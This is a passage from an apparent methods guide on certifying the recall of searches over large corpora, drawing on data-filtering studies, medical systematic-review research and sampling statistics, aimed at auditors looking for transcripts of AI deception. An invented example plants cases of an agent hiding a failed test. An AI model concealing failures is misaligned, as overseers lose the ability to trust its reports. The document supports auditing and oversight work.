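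The first figure is also easier to achieve than it looks. Three quarters of its relevant documents are rewrites, and the lectures were generated with instructions to keep all technical terminology, which is what the blocklist searches for. The original papers come from the same set that supplied the blocklist's terms. A web page that explained the same science in plain words would be a harder test. The classifier reviews only flagged documents, so adding it can improve precision but cannot raise recall, and may lower it.

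O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the filters performed on the actual training data, because labelling so much of it would be too hard. As indirect evidence, they report that filtering cut the model's score on WMDP's biology questions to near the level of random guessing, which they say suggests "sufficiently high recall".

This argument has some force because the aim was an ignorant model, and the score measures ignorance directly in models trained on real, varied data. If large amounts of the relevant text had survived filtering, a model trained on 550 billion tokens should have learned some of it. The filtered models were also close to guessing on a version of the test where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. They scored between 24 and 27 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 36 percent for the unfiltered model.

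The result is less clear on ordinary multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the models trained on filtered data still scored 34 to 37 percent, compared with 43 percent for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed only between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The rest may come from test-taking skill, general biology knowledge, or relevant documents that the filter missed.

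Even a score of exactly 25 percent would be weak evidence about recall. The unfiltered model scored only about 53 percent on the full test, and a larger model might learn from the text the filter missed. The test questions and the blocklist's terms also came from the same set of papers, so both would miss any subject those papers left out. And the filter removed a lot of harmless text, including an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid. Much of that text was biology, and losing it could lower the score even if the filter hadn't found most of the dangerous text.

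If one in 10,000 of the 375 million documents that passed the blocklist were relevant, the main training set would still contain about 37,500 relevant documents, more than the 24,453 papers in WMDP's collection of proxy knowledge. The model might learn too little from them to pass the test, but an auditor studying what it had learned would want to know they were there.

### Combining several detectors

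The Deep Ignorance stages run in series, so the weak filter removes a document only if both the first stage and the classifier flag it. To raise recall, an auditor can instead run several detectors and keep the union of their results, which is every document that at least one of them selects. This helps most when the detectors miss different documents. For example, an embedding search can find paraphrases that contain no keyword but miss the exact name of a virus, which a keyword search would find.

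Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give an exact formula for the share of relevant documents that a union misses. Put the detectors in any order and let *M₀* be the number of relevant documents in the collection. Let *M₁* be the number still missed after one detector, *M₂* after two, and so on. The catch rate of detector *j* is the share it finds of the relevant documents that all the earlier detectors missed:

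*c_j* = (*M_{j−1}* − *M_j*) / *M_{j−1}*

Rearranging gives *M_j* / *M_{j−1}* = 1 − *c_j*. If we multiply these ratios together, each intermediate count appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

miss rate of the union = *M_J* / *M₀* = (1 − *c₁*)(1 − *c₂*) … (1 − *c_J*)

Suppose a collection has 1,000 relevant documents, and the auditor uses keyword search, embedding search and a classifier, with catch rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1:

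| Detector | Still missed before | Catch rate | Newly found | Still missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 200 |
| Embedding search | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

The union misses 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9 percent, and its recall is 91 percent.

The formula requires each detector's catch rate among the documents still missed, and with those rates it holds even if the detectors aren't independent. Using a detector's recall on the whole collection instead can make the miss rate look too low. The classifier in this example might find 700 of the 1,000 relevant documents if it ran alone, but the other two detectors had already found 690 of them. Putting 0.7 in place of 0.1 would give a miss rate of 3 percent instead of the correct 9 percent. This error is likely in practice because some documents are easy for every method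 and others are hard for every method, especially when all the detectors learned from the same seeds.

The classifier's low catch rate means that it adds little to the other two detectors, not that it is a bad detector. Its rate would have been 0.7 if it had run first. Changing the order changes the individual rates but not the 9 percent. A weaker detector built from different seeds might add more to the other two.

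Adding a detector to a union never increases the number of missed documents, but it usually gives reviewers more to read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the auditor can count the extra documents before labelling any. If the classifier adds 20,000 documents to the candidate set and only ten are relevant, reviewers have to read 2,000 documents for each relevant one they find. That may still be worthwhile if the ten belong to a kind of deception that the corpus lacked.

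The auditor can design each new detector to catch what the earlier ones missed, for example by reading a sample of the excluded set and looking for patterns in the relevant documents there. The labels from that sample have then been used to design the search, so the auditor has to draw a fresh audit sample to test the result.

In a real search, the auditor has to estimate the catch rates from relevant documents drawn at random from the whole collection, including those that every detector missed. The later rates are especially hard to estimate. If the auditor had 100 such documents in the example, about ten would be left for the classifier, and it would catch about one. From one catch in ten, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is above about 0.5 percent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend using the individual rates to see what each detector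 contributes, and calculating the recall guarantee directly from the union.

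## Checks that use only documents already found

An auditor with a candidate set still needs to know what relevant documents it is missing. Labeling a random sample of the excluded set is the direct way to find out, but it takes many labels when relevant documents are rare. Medical reviewers, who have no complete list to sample from, use checks that take less work and rely on documents somebody has already found. These checks are good at exposing faults in a search, but they can't produce a recall certificate, though people sometimes read the results as one.

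### Relative recall in 105 medical reviews

Relative recall is the share of a known set of relevant documents that a search retrieves. In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) used it to test a filter for MEDLINE, a large database of medical articles. The filter was a list of search terms meant to pick out randomised trials. Researchers usually tested such filters by searching journals by hand and checking which trials the filter missed.

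To avoid that work, Sampson and colleagues took 105 Cochrane reviews, whose teams had searched a median of five databases and also used methods such as checking reference lists. The reviews included 2,014 trials, of which MEDLINE held 1,456. Three versions of the filter retrieved the following shares of the 1,456:

| Version of the filter | Trials retrieved | Relative recall | Reviews with no trial missed | Most trials missed in one review |
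|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 1,422 | 98% | 86 | 10 |
| Narrower | 1,370 | 94% | 72 | 16 |
| Narrowest | 1,322 | 91% | 57 | 23 |

The broadest version missed 34 trials, 10 of which came from a single review of treatments for a herpes infection of the eye. An auditor should expect missed documents to cluster like this and calculate relative recall for each kind of document as well as overall.

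The 98 percent figure probably overestimates recall. Sampson and colleagues chose reviews that had used the filter to search MEDLINE, so a trial that the filter missed could enter the known set only if the reviewers found it another way. Many reviewers had a good chance of doing so, since 87 percent of the reviews also used a large register of trials. The denominator also leaves out the 558 trials that MEDLINE didn't hold. Counting them lowers recall for the broadest version of the filter to roughly 70 percent.

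Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall can be high while actual recall is close to zero, because all the searches that produced the known set may have missed the same documents. They pooled many reviews to reduce this risk, which helps if a few of the reviews used poor searches but not if they all used similar ones.

### Building a benchmark

*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* describes how to run this check on a new search:

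1. Collect relevant documents from varied sources before writing the search, and avoid the databases that the search will use.
2. Look up each one in the collection by an ID number and set aside any that the collection lacks.
3. Run the search and count how many of the remaining documents it returns.
4. Read the ones it missed, work out why, and revise the search.

For a search on deception, the auditor could take transcripts from incident reports, published evaluations and colleagues' files. Documents missing from the collection are also useful, because they may point to a source the auditor should have included.

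If the auditor adds words from the missed documents to the search and runs it again, the score will rise even if the search is no better at finding other documents, so the benchmark is no longer a fair test. It is safer to split the benchmark in two before starting, use one half to improve the search, and keep the other half for a single test at the end.

Hardly anyone reports such a test. In the guide's sample of 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and 100 Cochrane protocols (plans for reviews) from the same year, one review and one protocol mentioned a benchmark. The guide gives no pass mark and says that nobody has established how large a benchmark should be. Published benchmarks for testing search filters have contained between 15 and 1,347 studies.

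The score also depends on who collected the benchmark. *Electronic search strategies to identify reports of cluster randomized trials in MEDLINE* tested a simple search on several existing collections of trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics, to a treatment. The search found all 16 trials in a collection drawn from *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and two epidemiology journals, but only 15 of 21 in one drawn from two public health journals.

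### What 30 out of 30 proves

Suppose a search finds all 30 documents in a benchmark. If the 30 are a random draw from a large number of relevant documents, and the search's recall is *r*, the chance of finding all of them is *r*³⁰. At a recall of 90 percent, the chance is about 4 percent. Setting it to 5 percent gives the lower bound:

*r* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

The auditor could then say with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least about 90 percent. Finding ten out of ten would give a bound of only 74 percent, and a bound of 95 percent would require finding 59 out of 59.

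The calculation means very little unless the benchmark documents are drawn at random. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant documents, of which 600 are easy to find and 400 are hard. The search finds 99 percent of the easy ones and 25 percent of the hard ones, or 694 in all, so its recall is 69 percent. If the benchmark consists of 30 easy documents, the search will find all 30 about three times in four. If the 30 were drawn at random from all 1,000, it would find all of them less than once in 50,000 attempts.

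Known documents tend to be easy to find, because somebody has already found them. Published examples of deceptive transcripts, for instance, are often cases that a monitor flagged or that a researcher thought clear enough to publish. The test of the Deep Ignorance blocklist had a similar weakness.

A poor score is more informative than a good one. A search that misses 10 of 30 known documents has a serious fault, and it probably misses an even larger share of the documents nobody knows about.

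### How much database searches miss

Studies of medical databases suggest what the hard documents look like. Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2022), in *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*, checked which of the 2,080 references in 60 Cochrane reviews the reviewers' own searches had retrieved from MEDLINE, Embase (another large medical database) and CENTRAL (Cochrane's register of trials). The three databases together held 96 percent of the references, but the searches retrieved only 83 percent.

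That left 265 references that the searches missed even though they were in the databases. About 30 percent of these had no abstract, compared with 11 percent of the references the searches found, so there was little text for the search terms to match. The missed references were also more likely to date from before 1991. Recall was 92 percent for studies of drugs, which have standard names, and 74 percent for studies of other treatments, such as diet, exercise and psychological therapy. Deception is probably more like therapy than drugs, because people describe it in so many ways.

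Ewald and colleagues also asked the original reviewers whether the missing studies mattered. For 54 of the 60 reviews, the conclusion would have been the same and just as certain with only the three databases. In one it would have reversed, and in three no conclusion would have been possible. This is fairly reassuring for a medical reviewer who wants the average effect of a treatment, but less so for an auditor who may need examples of every kind of case.

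Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, examined 58 reviews for which Bramer, a librarian, had designed and run the searches:

| Database | Share of references retrieved |
|---|---|
| Embase | 85.9% |
| MEDLINE | 78.8% |
| Web of Science | 68.1% |
| Google Scholar | 34.4% |
| All four | 98.3% |

About 17 percent of the references turned up in only one database. Bramer and colleagues estimate that 60 percent of published reviews fail to retrieve 95 percent of the available relevant references, often because the reviewers skipped an important database. The 98.3 percent is a share of the 1,746 references that at least one database search found. It excludes another 84 that the reviewers had included but none of the searches retrieved. With those added, the four databases found about 94 percent.

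Google Scholar's figure is low even though *Is the coverage of google scholar enough to be used alone* reports that Google Scholar contained all 738 studies from 29 reviews. The results differ because Bramer usually took only the first 200 results. An embedding search has the same limitation. It ranks every document in the collection, but an auditor who reads only the top 10,000 will miss a document ranked 50,000th.

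All these studies treat the references in finished reviews as the full set of relevant documents. *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews*, a similar study of muscle and joint disorders, acknowledges that this assumes the original searches missed no relevant documents. If they missed any, the true losses are larger.

### Checking the search itself

An experienced colleague can find many faults just by reading the search. Medical librarians do this with a checklist called PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), which covers the search's fit to the question, the way terms are combined, missing subject headings or words, spelling and syntax, and limits on the results. Someone reviewing an AI audit would also need to see the relevance rule, the prompts, the score thresholds and how the software splits long documents.

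Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, checked 137 published searches of PubMed, the free interface to MEDLINE. They found errors in 92.7 percent of the searches, and errors of a kind that lowers recall in 78.1 percent. More than half lacked synonyms, and about half lacked variants of a word, such as plurals. Some errors were easy to overlook. For example, an asterisk normally told PubMed to accept any word ending, but six searches put it inside quotation marks, where it had no effect.

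These percentages may make the problem look worse than it is, because Salvador-Oliván and colleagues counted a search as faulty if it left out even one synonym listed in MEDLINE's official vocabulary. They showed that correcting sample errors changed the number of records retrieved, but they didn't measure how many relevant studies each review had lost.

Outsiders can check a search only if they know exactly what it was. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) sets out what reviewers should report, including the databases, the full search text, any limits, the dates and the number of records found. It also calls for a description of any peer review of the search, but doesn't require a benchmark test.

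Few reviews meet this standard. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, examined 453 database searches from 100 reviews. Only 22 searches included all six details that they considered essential. They could rerun 88 searches and compare the number of records with the original. Of these, 47 came within 10 percent and six were off by more than 1,000 percent. Only one of the 100 reviews met their full standard for a reproducible search. *Reliability and reproducibility of systematic reviews informing the 2020–2025 Dietary Guidelines*, which looked at eight reviews behind official American dietary advice, also judged their search reporting suboptimal.

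Even well-documented searches can be hard to repeat. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) chose ten reviews that had published their full search text. Two specialists with over 25 years' experience each reran the searches. Of the 43 searches they could compare, one specialist's result count differed from the original by more than 10 percent in 25 searches, and the other's did in 21.

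Hamilton and colleagues add that discrepancies seldom meaningfully changed the reviews' statistical results. This doesn't show that the differences between searches were harmless, because the people who recalculated the results used only articles that the original reviewers had already collected. Any study that only the new searches would have found was left out.

An auditor with a frozen collection can set a stricter standard than 10 percent. If the log records the collection version, query, embedding model and threshold, another person should be able to retrieve exactly the same documents. They should compare document IDs, because two searches can return the same number of documents without returning the same ones. Even a perfect match does not show that recall is high, since a search that misses relevant documents will miss the same ones every time.

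### Planted documents

The auditor can write examples instead of looking for known ones, then hide them in a copy of the collection and see whether the search returns them. This tests the whole process, including steps that reviewers may not think to check, where the software might skip a file format, cut off long logs or discard text in other languages. The auditor knows exactly how many planted documents the search should return, and can plant kinds for which no real example is available.

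It helps to plant the same case in several forms. Suppose the auditor writes 25 cases in which an agent hides a failed test, and produces four versions of each:

| Version | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Says outright that the agent is lying | 25 | 25 |
| Describes the same act in neutral words | 25 | 18 |
| Is in another language | 25 | 12 |
| Buries the act in a log of several hundred steps | 25 | 3 |

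In this invented example, the search clearly performs poorly on long logs, and splitting them into passages may fix that. The total of 58 out of 100 isn't an estimate of recall, because the auditor chose how many of each version to plant. If the auditor had planted 97 outright lies and one of each other version, the same search would have found about 98 percent.

The main weakness of planting documents is that people can plant only the kinds they think of. They also tend to write examples that clearly fit the relevance rule and use its vocabulary, which makes them easier to find than real ones. Using a language model to write the documents saves time but can make the test circular. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language models could write seed documents when real ones are scarce. If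 the same model wrote both the seeds and the planted documents, a high score might mean only that the search can find text in that model's style. The auditor also has to remove the planted documents before using the corpus to study the model.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If 80 percent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80 percent of the fish. An auditor can do the same with two searches. Suppose search A finds 400 relevant documents, search B finds 300, and both find 240 of the same ones:

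| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 240 | 160 |
| Missed by A | 60 | unknown |

A found 240 of B's 300 documents, or 80 percent. If A also found 80 percent of all the relevant documents, the total is 400 / 0.8 = 500. More generally,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

Together the searches found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 documents, so recall looks like 92 percent, with 40 documents missing.

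The estimate assumes that the collection doesn't change between searches, that the auditor can tell when both searches have found the same document, and that documents found by one search are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. The last assumption is usually wrong, because documents that are hard to find with one search tend to be hard to find with the other.

Suppose there are another 300 relevant documents that neither search can find because they share no vocabulary with the seeds. The total is then 800, and true recall is 460 / 800 = 57.5 percent. The table doesn't change, so the auditor still calculates 92 percent. The standard confidence interval for the total, about 482 to 518, also misses the true figure, because it allows for chance but not for documents that neither search can find.

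The recall estimate can also be too low. If one search works only in English and the other mostly in Chinese, they will have few documents in common, and the formula will give too large a total. If an auditor's searches have similar blind spots, the greater concern is a recall estimate that is too high.

Cooper, Varley-Campbell and colleagues (2018) found in *Systematic review identifies six metrics and one method* that only two of 50 studies of search effectiveness used capture-recapture. They cite criticism that researchers haven't properly examined whether the searches are independent. One way to guarantee independence is to replace search B with a random draw from the collection. The share of the draw's relevant documents that search A also found is then an ordinary sample estimate of A's recall.

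The overlap counts are still worth keeping. *Insights from search summary tables for evidence and gap maps* describes a table that records which source found each document. An auditor can use such a table to see whether a detector finds documents the others miss. If many documents were each found by only one detector, more are probably missing.

### Chao's estimator

Chao's estimator extends this idea to several searches. It uses only *f₁*, the number of relevant documents that exactly one search found, and *f₂*, the number that exactly two found. If most of the known documents turned up in only one search, the searches probably missed many others.

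To see where the formula comes from, suppose that an average of *λ* searches find each of *N* relevant documents, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent, fairly rare events. The expected numbers of documents found by no search, one search and two searches are

*f₀* = *N*e^(−*λ*)

*f₁* = *Nλ*e^(−*λ*)

*f₂* = *Nλ*²e^(−*λ*) / 2

Squaring *f₁* and dividing by 2*f₂* leaves *N*e^(−*λ*), which is *f₀*. The estimated number of missed documents is therefore *f₁*² / (2*f₂*).

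Bron and colleagues built this into a system for technology-assisted review. Four different classifiers and a random sampler take turns proposing documents, and a person labels them. On a dataset of 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant, the system had found 92 relevant documents after 500 labels. One member alone had found 40 of them and exactly two members had found 33. The estimate of the total was

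92 + 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 116

with a 95 percent confidence interval from 103 to 145. That is close to the true 120. The auditor would have estimated recall at 79 percent, and it was actually 77 percent.

The formula tolerates some differences in how hard documents are to find, but it then gives only a lower bound on the number of relevant documents, which makes recall look too high. A recall certificate requires an upper bound on that number.

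The error can be large. Suppose that half of 1,000 relevant documents are easy to find, each turning up in an average of two searches, and the other half are hard to find, each turning up in an average of only 0.1. The searches would find about 480 documents, and Chao's estimator would indicate that they had missed about 119. Estimated recall would be 80 percent, while true recall would be 48 percent.

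Bron and colleagues tested the method on 94 sets of documents from medical and other reviews, with 30 different sets of seeds for each, or 2,820 runs. They told the system to stop once its estimate of recall reached 95 percent:

| Estimate used | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% recall | Average share of documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the total | 84% | 10% | 23% |
| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 95.9% | 70% | 40% |

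The cautious version did well on average but stopped too early in 30 percent of runs, far more often than one would expect from a 95 percent interval. This may be partly because the system checked its estimate after every ten labels and stopped as soon as the estimate was high enough, a common problem with stopping rules.

Results would probably be worse in an AI audit. All four classifiers in the test used the same list of up to 3,000 words, so a document with unusual vocabulary could be hard for all of them. The random sampler, which chose about a fifth of the documents people read, could still find such documents. That was useful because most of the sets held only a few thousand documents. In a collection of 10 million, even a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one in a thousand of the relevant documents that the classifiers couldn't find.

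### Which failures these checks reveal

An auditor can run most of these checks in a few days, and it makes sense to do so before paying for a large random sample, while the search is still easy to change.

| Failure | Cheapest way to detect it |
|---|---|
| A syntax error or a badly chosen threshold | Peer review, or a benchmark of known documents |
| A missing synonym that a colleague would think of | Peer review |
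| A file format, language or length that the software mishandles | Planted documents |
| An unrecorded change to the collection or the embedding model | Rerunning the search and comparing document IDs |
| A detector that finds nothing new | A table of which detector found each document |
| Relevant documents worded unlike any known example | None of these checks |
| A kind of case that nobody has thought of | None of these checks |
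| Relevant documents that every detector ranks low | None of these checks, except by luck |

The failures in the last three rows are the most serious because they can remove a whole kind of case from the corpus. After a perfect benchmark test, the auditor can truthfully report that the search found 30 of 30 known documents, and should say where the 30 came from. To claim "recall of at least 90 percent," the auditor also has to draw documents at random from the excluded set, because labels from documents already found can't bound how many relevant documents the search missed.

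## Sampling what the search left out

To put an upper bound on how many relevant documents a search missed, the auditor draws a random sample of the excluded documents, labels them, and counts the relevant ones, or hits. Lawyers call this an elusion test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the candidate set can't replace this sample.

### Why labels from the candidate set are not enough

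In the earlier example, the search excluded 9,900,000 of 10,000,000 documents. Suppose an auditor has a method that uses only labels from the candidate set to compute an upper limit on the number of missed documents, and that this limit is correct at least 95 percent of the time, whichever documents are relevant. A second relevance rule could match the real one on every candidate but make every excluded document relevant. The method would give the same limit under both rules because the candidate labels are the same. Under the second rule, the search missed 9,900,000 documents, so the limit must be that high at least 95 percent of the time. The same is therefore true under the real rule. In the common-risk version, where the search found 30,000 relevant documents, such a limit guarantees recall of only 30,000 / 9,930,000, or 0.3 percent.

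The labels alone cannot rule out the possibility, however implausible, that all 9,900,000 excluded documents are about deception. Capture-recapture and Chao's estimator avoid the proof's conclusion only by assuming something about how easily the searches could have found the documents they missed. A random sample of the excluded set makes that assumption unnecessary.

### From hits to an upper bound

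Suppose the auditor labels *n* random documents from the excluded set and gets *k* hits. Let *a* be the chance of error that the auditor will accept, such as 0.05. The exact upper bound *U* on the elusion rate is the rate at which *k* or fewer hits would turn up with probability *a*:

sum over *i* = 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *U*^*i* × (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = *a*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* documents from *n*. If the true rate were higher than *U*, the probability of finding so few hits would be less than *a*. When *a* is 0.05, an auditor who always reports *U* will therefore be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. This holds only if the auditor fixed the search before seeing the labels.

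With no hits, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − *U*)^*n* = *a*, which gives

*U* = 1 − *a*^(1/*n*)

If 299 labels include no hits and *a* = 0.05, *U* is just under 1 percent. In this case *U* is approximately 3/*n*, so cutting the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 labels with no hits. With 9,900,000 excluded documents, a bound of 1 percent still allows up to 99,000 misses.

The textbook margin of error fails when a sample contains no relevant documents, because its width depends on the share of relevant documents in the sample and the interval then runs from zero to zero. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example of a search that found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000, for a recall of 25 percent. If an auditor labels 100 documents that the search returned and 100 that it excluded, the excluded sample will contain no relevant documents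 about one time in twenty, and the auditor will then estimate recall at 100 percent. The average estimate over all possible samples is 31 percent. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches this way have an incentive to draw small samples, since a small sample is less likely to contain a missed document.

Exact bounds are somewhat too cautious. For samples of 20, Webber found that exact intervals with a nominal confidence of 95 percent contained the true share 97.7 percent of the time on average. For recall, Webber recommends an approximate method that comes closer to 95 percent on average but can fall below it in particular cases. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a recall certificate must meet its stated confidence in every case, so it needs the exact bound.

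Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, shows how little a small sample can rule out, even when it contains no missed papers. To study how researchers test language models, Wang searched more than a million papers and identified 14,767 that introduced or updated a test. A classifier had excluded 980,323 papers at the first step. Wang checked 200 of them and found none that belonged in the study. The zero-hit formula gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent, or about 14,600 missed papers, nearly as many as the study included. That bound is only a rough guide, because Wang took 40 papers from each year instead of sampling all years in proportion. A second step excluded another 131,525 papers. Wang checked 50 of those and again found none that belonged, which leaves room for perhaps 7,600 more missed papers. The search may well have missed very few papers, but Wang rightly says that the checks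 don't prove it.

### Sampling without replacement

The binomial formula treats each draw as independent, as if the auditor put every document back before drawing the next. In practice, nobody labels the same document twice. If the excluded set holds *N₀* documents, of which *M* are relevant, the chance of no hits in *n* draws without replacement is

C(*N₀* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N₀*, *n*)

The exact upper limit is the largest *M* for which this chance is at least *a*. With one or more hits, the auditor instead uses the chance of getting that many or fewer.

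The correction matters only if the sample is a sizeable part of the excluded set. If 500 documents are labeled from a set of 1,000 and none is a hit, the exact limit is 4 missed documents and the binomial limit is 5. If 3,000 are labeled from 9,900,000, again with no hits, both limits are nearly 10,000 and differ by one or two documents. The binomial limit is conservative when there are no hits, so it is safe to use.

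Sampling from a fixed list answers an objection in *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models that screen medical literature. It advises against binomial intervals because they assume that the items are independent and identically distributed, which is unlikely for a set of abstracts. In the version without replacement, however, the documents and their labels are fixed and only the auditor's draw is random, so the bound holds even if the documents are near-copies of one another or come in clusters. The objection does apply if the auditor extends the result to next month's logs. *LLM4SCREENLIT* suggests drawing repeated subsamples from the labelled sample instead, but every subsample of a clean sample is also clean, so this would show no uncertainty.

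### What 3,000 labels show in the two versions

Suppose for now that the auditor has read the whole candidate set and knows how many relevant documents the search found. The recall certificate is then

recall ≥ found / (found + upper limit on missed)

With 3,000 clean labels, the upper bound on the elusion rate is 0.0998 percent, so the search may have missed up to about 9,900 documents. In the common-risk version, certified recall is 30,000 / 39,900, or 75 percent. In the rare-risk version it is 300 / 10,200, or 3 percent. Each hit lowers the figures further:

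| Hits in 3,000 labels | Upper limit on missed documents | Certified recall, common risk | Certified recall, rare risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 75% | 3% |
| 1 | 15,600 | 66% | 2% |
| 2 | 20,800 | 59% | 1% |

In both versions the search missed 990 documents, so true recall is 97 percent in one and 23 percent in the other. The certificates are correct but give much lower figures, because 3,000 labels are too few to distinguish 990 missed documents from 9,900.

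The test is sensitive to label errors because a single label can change the result by nine percentage points. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm notes that a reviewer who reads almost only irrelevant documents may start to mark borderline ones as irrelevant.

The sample also gives evidence about whether the search missed an entire kind of case. If the search had missed more than 9,900 documents of one kind, a clean sample would have been unlikely. Smaller kinds could easily go undetected. If the search missed all 500 documents about lying by omission, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one of them only about 14 percent of the time.

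To work out the sample size for a particular target, start with the number of misses that the target allows. For a recall target *t*,

most misses allowed = found × (1 − *t*) / *t*

Tran-Truong and colleagues use this formula to plan samples in their filtering system, and multiply the result by a safety factor below 1. In the rare-risk version, 75 percent recall allows 300 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 100 misses. That is about one in 99,000 excluded documents, and bounding the elusion rate at that level takes about 297,000 clean labels. The common-risk version allows 10,000 misses and needs just under 3,000 labels. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the number of relevant documents found.

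In the rare-risk example, true recall is 23 percent, so the larger sample would not support a certificate of 75 percent. The excluded set contains 990 relevant documents, and a labeled sample of 297,000 would include about 30 of them.

### The fewest labels that any audit can use

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that an auditor can't label many fewer than 297,000 documents, even by choosing them more cleverly. They consider any audit meant to rule out *m* or more misses among *N₀* excluded documents. The auditor may choose each document based on the labels so far, stop at any point, and read the whole candidate set as well.

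Say that the audit passes a search if it reports fewer than *m* misses. It must pass a search with no misses with probability at least 1 − *b*, and it must pass a search with *m* or more misses with probability at most *a*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Start with a search that missed nothing, and let *T* be the average number of excluded documents that the audit labels.
2. Now pick *m* excluded documents at random and make them relevant. The chance that the audit labels any of them is at most *mT*/*N₀*.
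3. If it labels none of them, it sees exactly what it would have seen before, so it gives the same answer.
4. It therefore passes this bad search with probability at least (1 − *b*) − *mT*/*N₀*, which must not exceed *a*.

Rearranging gives

*T* ≥ (1 − *a* − *b*) × *N₀* / *m*

A simple random sample with no hits needs about ln(1/*a*) × *N₀*/*m* labels to rule out *m* misses. This number grows in the same way as the minimum and differs only by a constant factor.

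In the rare-risk version, certifying 75 percent recall means ruling out 101 or more misses. If the audit must always pass a perfect search, *b* is zero and the minimum is 0.95 × 9,900,000 / 101, or about 93,000 labels. A simple random sample needs about 289,000, slightly fewer than the earlier 297,000 because this calculation accounts for sampling without replacement. Choosing documents cleverly could therefore reduce the labeling to about a third at best. This minimum assumes that the audit must be valid however the relevant documents are arranged, even if they are the ones with the lowest proxy scores. It is also the minimum for a search that missed nothing. The auditor can reduce the number of labels proportionally by shrinking the excluded set or by finding more relevant documents, which raises the number of misses the target allows.

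### How often a good search gets a clean sample

Planning for a clean sample gives the smallest number of labels, but even a good search may not produce one. If the sample is just large enough for a clean result to certify the target, then

chance of a clean sample ≈ *a*^(documents missed / most misses allowed)

The common-risk search missed 990 documents, and its true recall is 97 percent:

| Recall target | Most misses allowed | Clean labels needed | Chance of a clean sample |
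|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 90% | 3,333 | 8,900 | 41% |
| 95% | 1,579 | 18,800 | 15% |

So an auditor who draws 8,900 documents to certify 90 percent recall will fail more often than not, even though the search's recall is well above the target. Dimm does the same calculation for a 70 percent target, allowing a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a search at that level. In that case, a search needs recall above 94 percent to be more likely to pass than fail. If the auditor kept drawing new samples until one passed, the stated confidence would be false.

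Dimm concludes that the zero-hit test is useless. That seems too harsh if the auditor reports the certified recall instead of a pass or a fail, because one hit then only lowers the figure. An auditor who needs to meet a fixed target should plan for a few hits. In the common-risk version, about 23,000 labels would certify 90 percent recall with up to three hits, and this search would pass about 80 percent of the time. This plan needs more than twice as many labels as the zero-hit plan and is about twice as likely to succeed.

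Estimating recall to within about five percentage points takes still more work. In the method that Dimm describes as standard, reviewers label random documents from the whole collection until they have about 400 relevant ones, then check what share of those the search found. This takes about 129,000 labels at the prevalence in the common-risk version and about 3.1 million in the rare-risk version.

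### When the number found is also an estimate

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows exactly how many relevant documents the search found. Knowing this requires labelling all 100,000 candidates to the same standard as the audit sample. ACEDS reports that lawyers frequently use the reviewers' own count instead and draw only an elusion sample, an approach that relies on assumptions that often go unexamined.

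The alternative is to draw a separate random sample from the candidate set. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) proposes this for lawsuits and suggests labelling 400 of the documents identified for production, 400 that reviewers rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. The last sample is the largest because relevant documents are rarest there. Even if none of those 1,600 is relevant, the upper bound on the elusion rate is 0.23 percent, or about 22,800 documents in a set of 9,900,000.

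Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn the idea into a certificate. The sample from the candidate set gives a lower limit *L* on the number found, with error probability *a₁*. The sample from the excluded set gives an upper limit *H* on the number missed, with error probability *a₀*. Recall rises with the number found and falls with the number missed, so

recall ≥ *L* / (*L* + *H*)

with confidence of at least 1 − *a₀* − *a₁*. The lower limit works like the upper one in reverse: *L* is the smallest number of relevant candidates that would give at least as many hits as the auditor saw with probability *a₁* or more.

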